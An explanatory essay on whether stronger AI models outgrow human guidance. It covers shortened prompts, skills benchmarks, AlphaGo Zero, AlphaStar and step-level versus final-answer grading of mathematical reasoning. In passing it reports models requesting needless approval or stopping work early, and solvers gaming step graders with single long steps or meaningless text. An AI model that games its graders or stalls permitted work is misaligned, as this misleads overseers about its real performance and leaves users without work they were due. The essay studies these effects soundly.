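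Cat Wu told the programmer Simon Willison that the older models still receive the full prompt (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Anthropic could have given every model the short version, so it presumably believes that the weaker ones still need the detail. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar said that early Claude 4 models benefited from many examples, whereas removing examples had been "extremely helpful" for newer models, which were more creative than the examples.

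Anthropic published no scores for either claim. Its one measured result was that deleting most of the prompt caused no loss on its tests. This shows that the deleted text had stopped helping, but not that it had been doing harm. The tests may also have missed some losses, since a coding evaluation that checks whether a program works might not detect worse comments in the code.

OpenAI made a similar change in October 2026 to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It replaced much of the detailed guidance on style with principles but kept firm boundaries. The prompting guides also keep such boundaries. OpenAI advises developers to reserve words like "always" and "never" for safety rules, required output and actions the model should never take. Even very capable models still need these instructions, because they cannot work out from their own knowledge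 whether a particular user has authorized them to delete a database.

Prompts have not simply kept getting shorter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to them. An unclear or conflicting line in an instruction file may cause it to stop work early. *Using GPT-6.2* offers developers several paragraphs of suggested instructions about writing style, when to consult the user, and how to fit new code into an existing project. Some of these correct habits of the new model, such as proposing a next step and waiting for confirmation when it could continue.

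### Written procedures that help strong models

The best evidence against a general reversal comes from skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs or examples, for a certain kind of task. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs and editing files, opens the folder when it needs the instructions.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that human experts had prepared. It covered 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

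In the published figures, the correlation between an agent's score without skills and its gain from them is almost exactly zero. If strong models had outgrown this kind of help, those that scored highest without skills should have gained least. GPT-5.5 had the highest score without skills, 51.5%, and gained 15.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest, 16.0%, and gained only 4.1. The weakest model may have been like the students in Tina Seufert's experiment who knew too little to use the help.

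The average gain is probably too high an estimate for ordinary work, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, but these losses could easily be chance, since the largest was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 attempts at that task.

Li and colleagues found a plausible reason for the losses in the records of the agents' work. The harmful skills tended to prescribe one correct but needlessly heavy method, sometimes in place of a better one the agent would have used unprompted. The length of the instructions also mattered. Compact and standard-length skills brought gains of about 20 points, while comprehensive ones brought only 0.7. But different tasks came with different skills, so the tasks with the longest instructions may have been unusual in other ways.

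In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) removed that problem by rewriting the same skills in several forms for 30 of the tasks. One version gave general principles, another gave a detailed checklist, and a third, with a medium level of detail, came with or without one worked example. Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.5 and a weaker model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, five times on every task in every condition.

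| Average pass rate | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original skill | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |
| Medium detail | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Medium detail with a worked example | 62.0% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.5 did about equally well with principles and with a checklist, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with the checklist, a difference that could be chance. If the models were like the apprentices, the stronger one would have done better with principles and the weaker one with the checklist. A small effect of that kind is still possible, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences of less than about 8 points. The worked example added about one point for each model. Access to a skill made a far larger difference than the skill's level of detail, and the stronger model gained more from that access.

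*MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used guides that people had written for other people. A program turned web pages about desktop software, the game Minecraft, and card and tile games into skills, then revised the skills after failed attempts. All six models improved in all three areas. Claude Opus 4.6, the best without help, rose from 56.9 to 69.6 on average, and Qwen3.6-Plus, the weakest, rose from 26.7 to 51.9. The best model gained about half as much as the weakest, which resembles the partial reversals among human learners.

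The original web pages made no difference on desktop software and slightly lowered average scores in the games. Che and colleagues attribute this to the pages containing steps for other tasks, unstated assumptions about the starting point, and advice that no longer applied once the agent had left the expected path. Most of the improvement in the games came from revising the skills based on what had gone wrong, so an agent needed more than access to the right information.

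### Easy and hard tasks

The apprentice research suggests that help should become useful again when the material is hard enough. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this for AI. Its 107 tasks come from operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as routing freight or scheduling staff. An agent must turn business data and rules into a plan that breaks no rule and is close enough to the best known solution.

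With expert-written skills, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 17.7% to 21.5% on hard tasks but fell from 39.0% to 36.2% on medium tasks and from 62.5% to 59.8% on easy ones. This is what one would expect if the experts' procedures prevented mistakes on hard problems and hindered the agent on easy ones. But each difference amounts to about one task, and the researchers ran each condition only once. They call the result descriptive evidence, and on its own it is very weak.

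A set of more generic skills had a larger negative effect. It lowered the pass rate on easy tasks to 46.9%, though it raised the rate slightly on hard ones. The researchers also noticed that an agent could follow a procedure faithfully and become more confident in its answer without being more likely to be right. A supervisor who judged the work by whether the agent followed the steps would have missed this.

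### What the model lacks and what it already has

Most of these results make sense if instructions help only when they supply something the model would not have come up with itself. In SkillsBench, instructions added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. The paper suggests this is because models learn far more in training about programming and mathematics than about, say, processing scientific signals.

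In a more direct test from the same study, three agents wrote their own skills and then attempted the tasks with only those. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills, whereas the experts' skills had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the loss arose because the agents spent effort on writing the skills and sometimes never opened them. But if the agents had only needed written instructions, their own should have provided some of the benefit.

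The distinction is often clearest for facts. A model cannot know from general training that one company keeps all its data types in a single file. Anthropic recommends recording such peculiarities and leaving out whatever the model could learn by looking at the project. Written procedures can also help when they are new to the model, as the gains in natural science show.

A model may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Che and colleagues describe a Minecraft task in which agents were given bamboo and had to make sticks. Agents without a guide tried the usual recipe, which needs wooden planks, and searched for wood until they ran out of steps, while agents with the guide used the bamboo. Some of these models had very probably seen the bamboo recipe in training, but this made no difference without the guide. Whether an instruction is needed therefore depends on what the model does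 without one, which a developer can find out only by testing.

### A reversal without working memory

Cognitive load theory explains the human effect by the small capacity of working memory. That is unlikely to explain Khan's result, because four short rules would hardly have overloaded GPT-5, which can work with documents many pages long.

A simpler account is that the rule stayed the same while the model's judgment improved. Suppose a rule gives the right instruction in a share $r$ of cases, the model's own judgment is right in a share $p$, and the model obeys the rule in a share $c$ of cases, whether or not the rule fits. Compared with leaving the model alone, the rule changes the share of right decisions by

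$$c\,(r - p).$$

Wu told Willison that some instructions in Claude Code's old prompt were right about 90% of the time. One required the model to verify every change to a program's user interface, which is excessive when the change is a single word of text. A model that judges 80% of such cases correctly on its own would gain 10 percentage points of accuracy by always following a rule that is right 90% of the time, but a model that judges 97% correctly would lose 7.

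The more closely a model follows its instructions, the more good ones help and bad ones harm its work. Stronger models tend to follow instructions more closely, so a flawed rule may do them more harm even though they need the rule less. The report that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to stray instructions in its files is consistent with this. Khan suggests that models may also handle formal rules less well because they are unfamiliar, since models learn from human feedback on mostly plain, conversational requests.

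On this account, a rule that is always right can never do harm, even if it is redundant, whereas in cognitive load theory even correct help can hinder an expert. The results so far mostly fit the simpler account. Xu and Wu's worked example did no measurable harm to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported no loss and no measured gain when it deleted instructions that its newer models no longer needed.

Some exceptions look more like the human case. Anthropic found requests that gave Claude conflicting instructions, one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted but had to reason more carefully to do so, much as an experienced learner must reconcile a printed method with their own. Repeating a correct instruction can also change its effect. OpenAI warns that repeating "ask first" may lead GPT-5.6 to request approval for safe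 actions that nobody wanted to review.

OpenAI advises developers to shorten a prompt by removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. This resembles fading, except that the developer can restore a deleted instruction and lose nothing. The method requires tests that someone can score, because without them a developer can't reliably tell whether a rule is still right more often than the model.

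## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human moves

The best-known case of a learner that did better without human teachers comes from the board game Go. It involves training, which changes a model's weights, unlike deleting a prompt. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can work through every continuation.

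### The first AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat a professional on a full-sized board. A neural network first learned to predict the human player's next move in 30 million positions from games people had played on an internet server. This amounts to labeling every step, with the human move counted as right and every other move as wrong, regardless of who won the game. The network predicted 57% of moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

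The researchers then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. In this stage, the copy was scored only on each game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It soon won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The finished program combined its networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. The search used the human-trained network to decide which moves to consider first, which worked better than using the copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people choose from a range of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the copy to find a single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

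### Starting from random play

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and the rules of the game. It never saw a human move. At each turn of a game against itself, it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and usually found a better move than its network would have chosen alone. Training then reduced the following quantity (leaving out a term that keeps the weights small):

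$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction of the result and $z$ is the actual result, 1 or −1. For each possible move $a$, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it and $\pi_a$ is the probability the search gave it. The first term trains the network to judge positions, and the second trains it to choose the moves the search would choose. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

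Google DeepMind (2017) wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher". AlphaGo Zero still had guidance on every move, but the guidance came from its own search. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final network scored 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with the search. Unlike a human teacher, whose knowledge stays roughly the same while the learner improves, the search improved along with the network and stayed far ahead of it.

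After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games.

| Program | Human moves in training | Elo rating | Match against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 | None reported |
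| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 | Lost 0–100 to the three-day version |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Lost 11–89 to the 40-day version |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 | |

The 100–0 result exaggerates the harm done by human moves, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 points. AlphaGo Master had the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started by imitating human moves and used some hand-designed inputs. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee and only 327 below AlphaGo Zero. Most of the progress since the match with Lee Sedol therefore did not depend on discarding human moves.

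For a more direct comparison, the researchers trained a second network, with the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, to predict human moves. On a set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. Even after 40 days, the larger self-taught network predicted only 51.3% of professional moves. A supervisor who graded each move by whether a professional would have played it would therefore have rated the stronger player lower.

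AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. It found many standard corner sequences by itself and later dropped some for variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are long capturing sequences, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

### Why copying each move holds a strong player back

Suppose strong players in some position choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time. Nobody plays move C, which would win more often than either. A network trained to predict human moves gets its best score by giving A a probability of 70%, B 30% and C zero. If it started to play C, its score would get worse and training would push it back toward A and B.

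This does no harm while the network is weak, because A and B are both much better than the moves it would otherwise make. But the labels don't improve, and the learner's own judgment overtakes them, as with the old rules in Claude Code's prompt. Training on the result of the game avoids this limit, because C wins more games and so earns more reward.

Human moves can still help. The first AlphaGo learned from them and then beat the best players in the world, because self-play and search could improve on what it had copied. Human moves also gave the comparison network a better start. AlphaGo Zero could do without that start because it could play millions of games, and even two players making random moves will produce a winner to learn from.

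### StarCraft II and AlphaStar

Random play is much less useful in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. An agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions in a ten-minute game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will play worse at first because it does not know how to use them. It is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions that would make aircraft worthwhile.

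Their agent, AlphaStar, therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong human players. This alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days against many past versions of itself and against agents trained to find its weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

The researchers also measured how much the human games had contributed, using shorter training runs on one map.

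| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitating agent's choices | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

A program that does nothing scores zero on this scale, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. Without human data, the agent was weaker than that opponent. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but the agent would have needed to improve a great deal.

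The penalty for departing from human play raised AlphaStar's rating by 380 points, even though it stayed in force throughout training. It seems to have helped by keeping the agent trying the full range of human strategies when it might have settled on a few. Unlike pure imitation, it still let the agent choose a better move if that move won enough games to outweigh the penalty.

### Kickstarting: a teacher whose influence fades

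AlphaStar kept its human anchor, but a teacher can also fade out during training. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at DeepMind with a small, previously trained agent as the teacher and a larger new agent as the student. They trained the student on 30 tasks in three-dimensional virtual worlds, such as finding a way through a maze. At every step, the student learned both from the task's reward and from what the teacher would have done in its place. Training reduced

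$$\text{loss} = \text{reinforcement learning loss} + \lambda_k \times \text{disagreement with the teacher},$$

where $\lambda_k$ sets how much the teacher counts at stage $k$ of training. With $\lambda_k$ at zero, only the reward matters.

The teacher's final score was 39.7, on a scale where 100 is human performance. The table shows the student's scores early in training and at the end, with training measured by the number of frames of the virtual worlds the student had seen.

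| Teacher's weight, $\lambda_k$ | After 1 billion frames | After 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

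With a constant teacher, the student was almost 9 points ahead of an untaught one at first and almost 11 points behind at the end. This is a full expertise reversal in a machine, and unlike the apprentices' instructors, the teacher was weaker than its student could become. Schmitt and colleagues explain that the student's training put too much weight on matching the teacher, so the student stopped improving near the teacher's level. Most of the students whose teacher faded out did better than the untaught one, so early help from a weak teacher can have a lasting benefit if it ends soon enough. Fading over 4 billion frames seems to have been too slow, though the exact differences between schedules may be partly due to chance.

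The researchers trained several students at once so that the weight would adjust automatically and nobody had to decide in advance when the student would outgrow its teacher. From time to time, students with low scores copied the network weights and settings of better ones, with small random changes. In the most successful student, the teacher's influence had almost vanished after 2 billion frames.

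The same method also worked despite a bad teacher. In another experiment, each task had its own specialist teacher, and the student's final score rose to 73.8. One specialist had never learned its task, laser tag against a single opponent, because it met the opponent too rarely to earn much reward. The method soon cut that teacher's weight to zero. The student still mastered the task by applying what it had learned from the specialist in laser tag against three opponents.

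### A cheap and exact verdict

All these learners could surpass their teachers because something other than the teacher's judgment determined how well they had done. AlphaGo Zero played its 29 million games without a person watching, and a computer applied the rules to find the winner. But the usual human scoring methods give no clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, so the researchers used more formal scoring rules in training.

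A computer can check many answers in programming and mathematics, just as it can check who won a game of Go. DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero, a language model, without human solutions to imitate. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model also set its own coding and mathematics tasks instead of using human ones, tried to solve them, and learned from automatic checks. It outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, it did not start from nothing, because it had already learned from human text.

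Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the human text as well in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. One part of their system searches all possible computer programs for ones whose output would be useful training data, and another part learns from that output. Neither part trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of natural data improved steadily as the researchers added computing power. They call this an initial proof of concept. Investors are already funding the broader idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $5 billion valuation for a startup cofounded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. The startup aims to build superintelligence with the methods of the game-playing programs.

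In ordinary conversation, no rule determines which of two replies is better. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) improved a language model's conversation without training data, but used a reward model to score the replies. According to the paper, the quality of the reward model then limits how good the learner can become. Removing the human examples does not help a learner surpass its supervisor if the supervisor still does the scoring.

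A verdict can also be exact but leave out part of what people want. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a reward for reaching their destination and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Such a reward does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side. In Go, a strange move that wins is a good move, but a driver must fit in with other people's habits. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise describes divergence from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play for real cars.

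Cornelisse and colleagues tested their cars among recordings of human drivers, who could not react to them. The self-taught car completed 96.7% of trips without colliding or leaving the road, while a car trained to imitate 52 days of human driving completed only 65.4%. But the self-taught car caused collisions on 2.1% of trips, compared with 1.6% for the imitator. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from human driving, based on just 30 minutes of recordings, the self-taught car caused collisions on 0.7% of trips and completed 96.8%, although it left the road slightly more often.

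## Grading each step of a mathematical solution: OpenAI's 2023 study and DeepSeek-R1

A computer can check the final answer to many mathematics problems, but judging the reasoning behind it usually takes a person or a trained model. This makes mathematics a good subject for comparing outcome supervision, which grades the final answer, with process supervision, which grades each step. In 2022 and 2023, results increasingly favored grading steps. But in 2025, DeepSeek-R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, learned mathematics without step grades.

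### Similar answers, fewer faulty steps

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison, on grade-school word problems. One solver, which produced the face mask solution, learned only from its own attempts that ended in the right number. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Each solver then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a trained grader picked one. The researchers trained one grader to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and another on human marks for each step.

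| Solver learned from | Solution picked by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two models gave about the same number of right answers, but the one that had learned from human solutions reached them through faulty steps much less often. The figures for faulty steps are rough because they come from only 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed.

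The grader trained on outcomes did almost as well as the one trained on human marks for each step, although the latter had only 1,560 marked solutions to learn from. The outcome-trained grader had apparently learned to check steps too. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning can more often lead to a highly rated result.

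### 800,000 marks from human graders

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, many more marks, and MATH, a much harder set of problems. Their solver was a version of GPT-4. Human graders marked a step positive if it was correct and easy to verify and moved the solution forward. They marked it neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

At first the graders saw several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This often led to long runs of reasonable steps that hardly approached an answer, so the researchers switched to showing whole solutions, which graders marked only up to the first negative step. The change also made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, because both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and step marks add only the location of the first mistake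 in an incorrect one.

Most of the solutions the researchers chose for marking had wrong final answers but high ratings from the current grading model. Solutions with obvious mistakes are less useful for training it. The researchers retrained the model after each of ten rounds and looked for new wrong solutions that it rated highly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. The finished collection has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

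The resulting process reward model gives each step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being correct. The score of a solution with $n$ steps is the product

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Because the step scores are multiplied, one doubtful step can sharply lower a solution's score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while nine at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give 0.27. Multiplying also lowers the scores of longer solutions, since thirty steps at 0.98 give only 0.55. This length penalty seems to have mattered little in practice, because scoring each solution by its worst step worked almost as well.

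For the main test, the solver generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems, and the step-trained grader picked the one it scored highest. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained grader with roughly ten times as many solutions in its training data. The gap widened as the number of solutions per problem grew. On recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained grader picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained one 63.8%.

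The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also compared smaller graders trained on identical sets of solutions. The large step-trained grader labeled these solutions in place of people. Of the smaller graders, the ones trained on step labels did better than the ones trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

One of the grading model's successes was on a trigonometry problem, to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solver got it right about once in a thousand attempts, and the grading model found a correct solution among the 1,860. But the grading model missed some subtler mistakes. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem is to find the probability that each bag ends up with its original colors. The solver counted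 five ways for this to happen, one per color, and the grading model accepted that count. There are actually ten ways, because Bob then has two balls of the color Alice gave him, so the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

### Choosing solutions and training a solver

All these scores measure how well a grader chooses among existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the grader to train the solver, though they called doing so a natural next step.

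Using a grader for reinforcement learning is riskier than using it only to choose among solutions. When the grader only chooses, its scores don't change what the solver writes, so a mistake the grader can't detect matters only if it happens to appear in one of those solutions. In reinforcement learning, the solver writes more of whatever scores well. An undetected mistake that starts out in one solution in ten thousand can become part of the solver's normal way of answering.

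*Stop Summation* (2025) describes several such failures. One way of calculating rewards from step scores penalized solutions with many steps, so the solver learned to write everything as one long step, which defeated the purpose of grading steps. In another case, the solver learned to write no real solution at all. The grader scored text from left to right, without seeing what came later, so it gave high scores to meaningless opening text even when nothing followed. The researchers responded by adding a check of the final answer, but training still collapsed after 365 updates when they doubled the weight of the step scores.

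### Training on final answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training of R1-Zero. The researchers started with a large language model and gave it no worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. A computer checked its mathematical answers against a key and ran its programs on test cases, and the model was rewarded for correct results. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

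The model attempted each question 16 times. If attempt $i$ received reward $r_i$, training used the number

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

to make that attempt more likely if $A_i$ was positive, and less likely if it was negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 each, while the others earn 0. Each right attempt gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The number applies to the whole attempt, including any bad steps.

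If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about which answers are right, so the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. R1-Zero initially scored 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high school competition. If every problem were equally hard, a model with that success rate would have a 93% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. The chance would be only 15% for a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A stronger model can therefore learn more from final answers and has less need for step grades, even if the quality of those grades stays the same.

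By the end of training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the same competition, or 86.7% when it took a majority vote among its own answers. Both scores were well above the average for human competitors. Its solutions had grown much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back over its steps. Rechecking became more common because it led to right answers, although the training never rewarded it directly.

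### Why DeepSeek gave up step graders

DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's three main reasons: a step is hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a trained step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining the grader to keep up would also have complicated the whole process.

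The problem of defining a step is clearer when a model reasons as R1-Zero did. OpenAI's graders stopped at the first bad step, which makes sense for a solution that goes straight from the question to the answer. A long attempt may include a mistake, a check that reveals it, and a correction. Under OpenAI's rule, grading would end at the mistake and the correction would get no credit. If graders marked the mistake as harmless because the model later fixed it, they would have to read to the end before judging any step.

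Judging steps is difficult largely because of the scale. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, roughly 70 times as many as OpenAI's graders had marked, and some were tens of thousands of words long. People could not have read them all, so any step grades would have had to come from another model.

Concerned about reward hacking, DeepSeek rejected every trained reward model for reasoning tasks, whether it scored steps or only the result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also attributes the risk to trained models rather than to grading steps. A process reward model predicts whether a step is good and can be wrong, so it brings back the risk of gaming that exact answer checks had removed. The paper instead gives each operation in a program a formal description of its allowed inputs and outputs, so that a computer can check individual steps exactly. *VeriGate*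 (2026) also keeps step grading, but it uses trained graders and lets a separate verifier control when their scores count.

### Human-style examples for readability

R1-Zero followed instructions poorly, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek returned to the original language model and first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. DeepSeek then repeated the reinforcement learning on final answers, adding a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. It found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people preferred the result.

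| Test (percentage score) | R1-Zero | R1 after the examples | R1 after the next stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The human-style examples greatly improved the model in a short time. R1 started again from the original model, which had scored 15.6% on AIME, so the first two columns do not show that the examples damaged it. The examples improved the model less than R1-Zero's long training did, and DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples.

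The finished R1 is better evidence that the examples hurt performance. It went through more stages of training than R1-Zero but did worse on the olympiad problems and the science questions. This fits the researchers' suspicion that human patterns of reasoning limit a strong model. However, the later stages also trained R1 to be helpful, harmless and consistent in its language, and any of these could have lowered its scores.

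DeepSeek reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and advises users to describe the problem and the desired format instead. This result is closer to the apprentices' experience than most of the results on prompts, although it concerns guidance rather than step grades.

### Did stronger models outgrow step grading?

Step grading helped with GPT-4's solutions in 2023, and a stronger model succeeded without it in 2025. The two studies used graders for different purposes, so the resemblance to the expertise reversal effect is superficial. OpenAI showed that a step-trained grader was better at choosing solutions, while DeepSeek concluded that trained graders were a poor source of rewards for large-scale training. Both findings can be true of the same grader and solver. DeepSeek also didn't report a second R1-Zero trained on step grades, so its study doesn't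 show whether step grading would have improved or worsened the results, or by how much.

DeepSeek's treatment of other tasks is also hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 was too capable for a trained grader. The company chose its grading method based on whether a reliable check existed. No exact check exists for whether a reply is helpful, so it used reward models to grade helpfulness, even though the model being trained was the same and equally capable. It did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. For helpfulness, it scored only the summary at the end of each response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

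But answer checkers were not new. Uesato and colleagues had trained a solver with them in 2022, and every problem in OpenAI's study had a checkable answer. DeepSeek also had a model that was right often enough to learn from those checks, and enough computing power for it to make millions of attempts. So the solver's strength mattered, but mainly because it made step grades less necessary, which is the mildest way supervision can stop helping.

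Grading final answers is also cheaper than grading steps, because an answer key costs almost nothing to reuse, while each new set of solutions needs new step marks. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes Monte Carlo estimation, the usual way to avoid human graders. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step gets a good label if many of the continuations reach the right answer. This costs less than paying people, but a false step can get a good label if the model recovers from it and still reaches the right answer.

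Poor labels seem to matter most on hard problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in the grade-school and MATH sets. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several graders on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. The first two graders below were built on the same small model. The third is an OpenAI reasoning model that was simply instructed to grade.

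| Grader | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on OpenAI's human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Trained on Monte Carlo labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| o1-mini, no special training | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

As the problems get harder from left to right, the grader trained on Monte Carlo labels becomes almost useless. A team that trained a strong solver with this grader might conclude that the solver had become too advanced for step grading, when the grader had never learned to judge work at that level. The reasoning model graded the hard problems far better, so their steps can be graded.

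A direct test would use one step grader to train a series of increasingly strong solvers and compare them with matching solvers trained only on final answers. The main studies did not do this. Lightman and colleagues used one solver for their large-scale comparison, and Fan and colleagues compared several graders with the same solver. Uesato and colleagues came closest. They left their step grader unchanged through five rounds of training in which the solver improved, because retraining graders had made no significant difference in early trials. The solver's error rate with a single attempt per problem fell from 41.1% to 34.4%, so the fixed grader was still useful. But the solver remained weak, so the result does not show what would happen with a strong one.

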